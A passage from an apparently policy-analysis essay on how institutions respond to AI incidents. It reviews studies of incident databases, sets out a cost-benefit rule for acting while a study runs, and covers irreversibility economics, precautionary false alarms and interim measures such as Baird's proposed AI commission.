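For the first response, study was mostly irrelevant. Ministers acted on the Grok images before anyone had published the large counts, and OpenAI announced safeguards for teenagers before the FTC had ordered its study. Legislators can also be slow even when they aren't waiting for scientists. The US Congress passed the Take It Down Act more than five years after a company counted sexual deepfakes in 2019.

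### Responses to a thousand other incidents

All six cases drew national attention, so they probably got more of a response than most incidents do. Two studies from 2025 examined much larger collections of incidents. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, used 1,060 entries from AIAAC, a volunteer-maintained public repository of incidents involving AI and automation. They identified ten kinds of response in a sample of 200 incidents, then had a language model check every incident for each kind.

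| Response | Incidents | Share | Who mostly did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% | AI companies |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% | Regulators and governments |
| Lawsuit or other legal action | 176 | 17% | Affected users |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 | 11% | AI companies |
| Fine, prosecution or other penalty | 114 | 11% | Regulators and governments |
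| Change to a system's design | 112 | 11% | AI companies |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9% | General public |
| New law or policy | 79 | 7% | Regulators and governments |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% | AI companies |
| End of a product or feature | 47 | 4% | AI companies |

In the published version, Xiao and colleagues group these responses under four goals. They found some acknowledgment of harm in 54 percent of incidents and some effort to establish responsibility in 47 percent, but a remedy in only 25 percent and reform in 20 percent. An earlier version put remedy at 15 percent and reform at 28 percent, probably because it counted removals and recalls as reform. If only penalties and compensation count as remedies, about one incident in seven led to one.

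Investigations were more than five times as common as compensation. This is consistent with the complaint that institutions would rather examine a harm than repair it, but the researchers did not test whether an investigation made compensation more or less likely. Many cases were also unfinished. For example, Garcia's suit against Character Technologies is recorded as a lawsuit, but the company agreed to settle it more than a year after the data ended.

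Like other incident databases, the repository relies mainly on news stories, and people whose harm no journalist covered probably received even less. The language model also made mistakes, agreeing with human coders on 87 percent of actions in a test sample. Such errors matter most for rare responses. If the model wrongly recorded compensation in 3 of every 100 incidents that had none, about 30 of the 65 compensation cases would be false.

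Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 4,743 reports about them. Since 2023, the database's editors have tagged reports that contain an official response from the company or agency that developed or used the system. They had tagged 163 reports about 48 incidents. When the researchers checked these reports, they found only five official statements that the organisation had made on its own initiative. The rest were mostly answers to journalists or the reactions of victims, parents and politicians.

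Knowing who was responsible did not seem to make a response more likely. The same organisation had built and used the system in 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of those with a tagged response. Incidents in which nobody could identify the developer or the user made up 9.4 percent of the total but 29 percent of those with a response. Most of these involved deepfakes. For example, after fake nude images of girls circulated at a New Jersey high school, the database recorded 21 responses, including some from parents, the school, the police and legislators.

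Most of the tagged responses to deepfakes were demands for action, so they show that people were angry, not that anyone was held responsible for the harm. The numbers are also small, and a few volunteers chose many of the reports. Richards and colleagues offer tentative evidence that organisations get better treatment than individuals. When a Microsoft system harmed an organisation, the company began an official investigation within a month, but when its chatbot Tay abused the public, Microsoft published a blog post.

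Neither study followed incidents over time in a way that could show where the delay arose, but they suggest the six cases are unusual mainly in how much happened afterwards. After about half of the incidents Xiao and colleagues examined, the press did not even report a statement from those responsible.

### A rule for acting while a study runs

Whether to act before a study is finished depends on what waiting would cost and how hard the action would be to undo. Suppose a city suspects that its fraud-detection program is wrongly cutting families off from benefits. An audit will take 12 months. In the meantime, the city could have a caseworker check each decision before it stops a payment. Acting during the audit beats waiting when

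q·p·h·T > c·T + (1 − q)·K

The letters stand for:

- q, the chance that the harm is real (here 0.6)
- p, the share of the harm that the measure would prevent (0.5)
- h, the harm per month if it is real (€100,000)
- T, the length of the study in months (12)
- c, the monthly cost of the measure (€10,000)
- K, the cost of undoing the measure if the harm proves unreal

The left side is the harm the city can expect to prevent, which in thousands of euros is 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 × 12 = 360. The right side is the expected cost. Twelve months of checking cost 120, and there is a 0.4 chance that the city will have to undo a measure that prevented no harm.

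If undoing it means only moving the caseworkers to other jobs and clearing a backlog, K might be 200. The expected cost is then 120 + 0.4 × 200 = 200, which is less than 360, so the city should act. But if the city had to cancel its software contract to bring in the checks, undoing that would mean buying the program again, and K might be 700. The expected cost is then 120 + 0.4 × 700 = 400, so the city should wait. The two choices have the same expected cost when K is 600.

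The rule also shows how much proof the city needs. With a K of 200, it should act if the harm has more than a 40 percent chance of being real. With a K of 700, the chance has to be above 63 percent, and if the measure costs nothing to undo, 20 percent is enough. This makes more precise what both sides in the Californian debate accepted about weak evidence and costly restrictions.

A long study strengthens the case for acting in the meantime, because the city pays K only once while the harm continues every month. In the example, each month of checking prevents an expected 30 of harm and costs 10, for a gain of 20. Even with a K of 700, acting is better if the audit takes more than 14 months. If the audit took 45 months, as the FTC's study of social media companies did, the checks would prevent 1,350 of expected harm and cost 730.

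The rule depends on some large assumptions. It measures all losses in the same unit, which is hard when the harm is a suicide or a humiliating picture. It also assumes that the harm is steady, that the study ends on time with the right answer, and that the city cannot fully repair the harm afterwards. The Dutch experience suggests that the last assumption is often realistic. The rule also adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. If a company pays for the measure and poor families suffer the harm, a government may reasonably give the families' losses more weight.

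The rule is least useful for possible catastrophes. Nobody can estimate q with any confidence for human extinction, and h would be so large that a tiny change in q could reverse the answer. The rule works much better for a feature like Grok's image editing, where c and K were so small that X should have switched it off even on a modest suspicion.

### The economics of irreversible choices

This simple rule is related to an old idea in environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wilderness whose future value is uncertain. Preserving a valley has extra value if the government may learn more in the meantime, because it can still build a dam there later but cannot undo the flooding. Economists call this extra value *quasi-option value*, which the OECD describes as the value of the information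 gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

A child's death or a leaked nude image is as irreversible as a flooded valley, which is a reason for precaution. But the OECD points out that a policy's costs can be irreversible too, for example when people have bought equipment that has only one use. A company that builds a costly age-checking system to satisfy an emergency rule will not get its money back if the rule turns out to be pointless. The theory therefore favours keeping open whichever choice would be harder to recover. In the rule, K represents the irreversible part of acting.

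The prospect of better science does not always justify earlier prevention. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) models a good whose use may cause damage that scientists will understand better later. It finds that scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only under a condition on people's *prudence*, roughly how much more they save when the future becomes more uncertain. People who expect an answer soon might sensibly take more risk now, because they can correct course when it arrives. *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* (Gollier and Treich, 2003) also examines when the precautionary principle is efficient. In a later discussion of climate change and similar problems, Gollier and Treich concluded that the advice to keep more flexibility under uncertainty has "a weak economic basis" once other effects, such as this reason to take more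 risk, are included.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) defend precaution on legal grounds. They argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI without waiting for scientific certainty. They acknowledge that the principle's exact legal meaning is disputed. Even if they are right, the obligation doesn't determine how expensive or permanent a measure should be, and California's two bills differed on both.

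In recent economic models of AI, the best pace of adoption depends on how people learn about harm. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the risks as time passes, and conclude that gradual adoption is best. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, objects that regulators may learn mainly from real use. In that case, delay postpones both the harm and the evidence of it, and faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner.

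Gans has a point about chatbots, since no laboratory test would have revealed how lonely teenagers behave over months of conversation. But his argument that learning from use justifies speed holds only if the people in charge respond when harm appears. Robodebt produced plenty of evidence within months of becoming automatic, yet the government kept sending letters for almost three more years.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. It proposes an adaptive cap on how fast a company may expand a technology, which regulators adjust as they learn more. This cap gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the true learning process is. X might have avoided much of the damage from Grok under such a cap. If the company had given the "Edit Image" button to a small group of users in December, it could have seen within days what they did with it.

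### How often early action is a false alarm

The rule's K matters only when the feared harm turns out to be unreal, so it would help to know how often that happens. Hansen and Tickner reviewed this question in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published by the European Environment Agency in 2013. They collected 88 cases in which critics had accused governments of regulating a harmless product or activity, then compared each accusation with the current science. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and scientists were by then highly confident that the suspected risk did not exist.

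Only four cases qualified:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return as badly as the year before.
- In 1976 the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu that never spread.
- In 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people.
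- American regulators were reluctant to allow food irradiation, which kills bacteria and which expert reviews have found safe for consumers.

The other 84 included 28 real risks, such as acid rain and asbestos in schools, and 32 cases in which the science was still unsettled. In another 11, no regulator had acted. In 7, the critics had looked at only part of the risk, and in the last 6, the real difficulty was that removing one danger might create another.

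Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that the fear of false alarms is "misplaced" is too strong, even though they found only four in 88 cases. The unsettled cases have not yet been shown to be either real risks or false alarms. Without them, there are 28 real risks and 4 false alarms, so one in eight was false. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, the figure would be 36 out of 64, or more than half. The cases also come mostly from a few books by critics rather than from a sample of all regulation, so the review is better evidence of how reliable those critics were than of how often governments overreact.

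The definition also drew objections from the Scientific Alliance. In a commentary published by Cambridge Network, the group complained that the definition depends on Hansen and Tickner's own judgement of what counts as high confidence, and that it excludes any scare that did not lead to regulation. The first complaint is fair, and Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently. The second matters less for governments deciding whether to regulate, although a scare can do damage without leading to regulation, as when British parents refused the measles vaccine. The commentary also wrongly says that the review treats the danger of that vaccine as unsettled. The review lists the vaccine scare as an alarm on which no regulator acted, and cites large studies that found no link with autism.

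The swine flu case shows how much harm an irreversible measure can do. About 40 million Americans had the vaccine before the authorities suspended the programme over a rare nerve disease, which was several times more common among vaccinated people. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases and six deaths, and the government later paid $83 million in compensation. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Storing it would have been much easier to undo (a lower K in the rule), but it might have protected fewer people (a lower p), because officials feared they could not distribute the vaccine fast enough once the flu was spreading.

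The saccharin label, by contrast, was easy to remove, and it encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners. The four mistakes are therefore better evidence for reversible measures than for waiting.

### Pairing interim measures with study

Hansen and Tickner recommend that governments fund research alongside measures that reduce a risk, and not treat the research as a measure in itself. They also want every decision to include a later review. A 1978 American rule on bacon is a good example. Nitrites protect cured meat against botulism but can form substances that cause cancer. The Department of Agriculture required less nitrite and an additive that blocks the harmful reaction, rather than banning nitrites or waiting for more research. It then tested the bacon and gave factories that failed a chance to correct their methods. Within a year of the start of testing, nearly all bacon had no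 detectable levels of the harmful substances.

For AI, the clearest proposal of this kind is Baird (2026), *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*. Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, wants Congress to immediately require independent reviewers inside AI companies and a government safety review. Meanwhile, a commission of legislators, former officials, companies, public interest groups and independent experts would have six months to report on what permanent regulation should look like.

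Baird's main precedent is a task force on intelligence sharing that the Markle Foundation set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001. She says the task force produced a blueprint in its first six months, and that agencies began to follow it well before the 9/11 Commission had finished and Congress had legislated. She ran the foundation at the time, so she is not a neutral judge of the task force's success. The example also shows only that a quick study can be useful, since the task force did not test whether emergency measures and study work well together.

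The rule gives different results for Baird's two immediate measures. Reviewers inside a company would be easy to withdraw if they found nothing, and what they saw could inform the commission, so they are an evidence-seeking policy as well as a safeguard. A safety review could do much more harm if it delayed the release of a useful model. Baird asks the commission to say what emergency action the government can take "in the meantime", but the first six months will be over by the time it reports. She does not say what happens to the two measures if the commission is late, and neither measure would compensate people AI has already harmed.

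A temporary measure needs an end date or a clear test for ending it, because otherwise it can stay in force after the reason for it is gone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew its approval of irradiated bacon in 1968 after studies found harm in animals. Hansen and Tickner consider the withdrawal reasonable given what was known at the time. But the World Health Organization did not declare irradiated food safe until 1981, and the FDA did not begin to approve more uses until 1983, 15 years after the withdrawal.

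Governments can also end a measure too early, as Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines did with their blocks on Grok. They could have kept the blocks until Grok passed an independent test, with a fixed date for the result. People who used Grok harmlessly would have lost the service for longer, but xAI would have had a strong reason to give the testers whatever they needed. A company that can keep selling its product during a study has much less reason to help the researchers finish.
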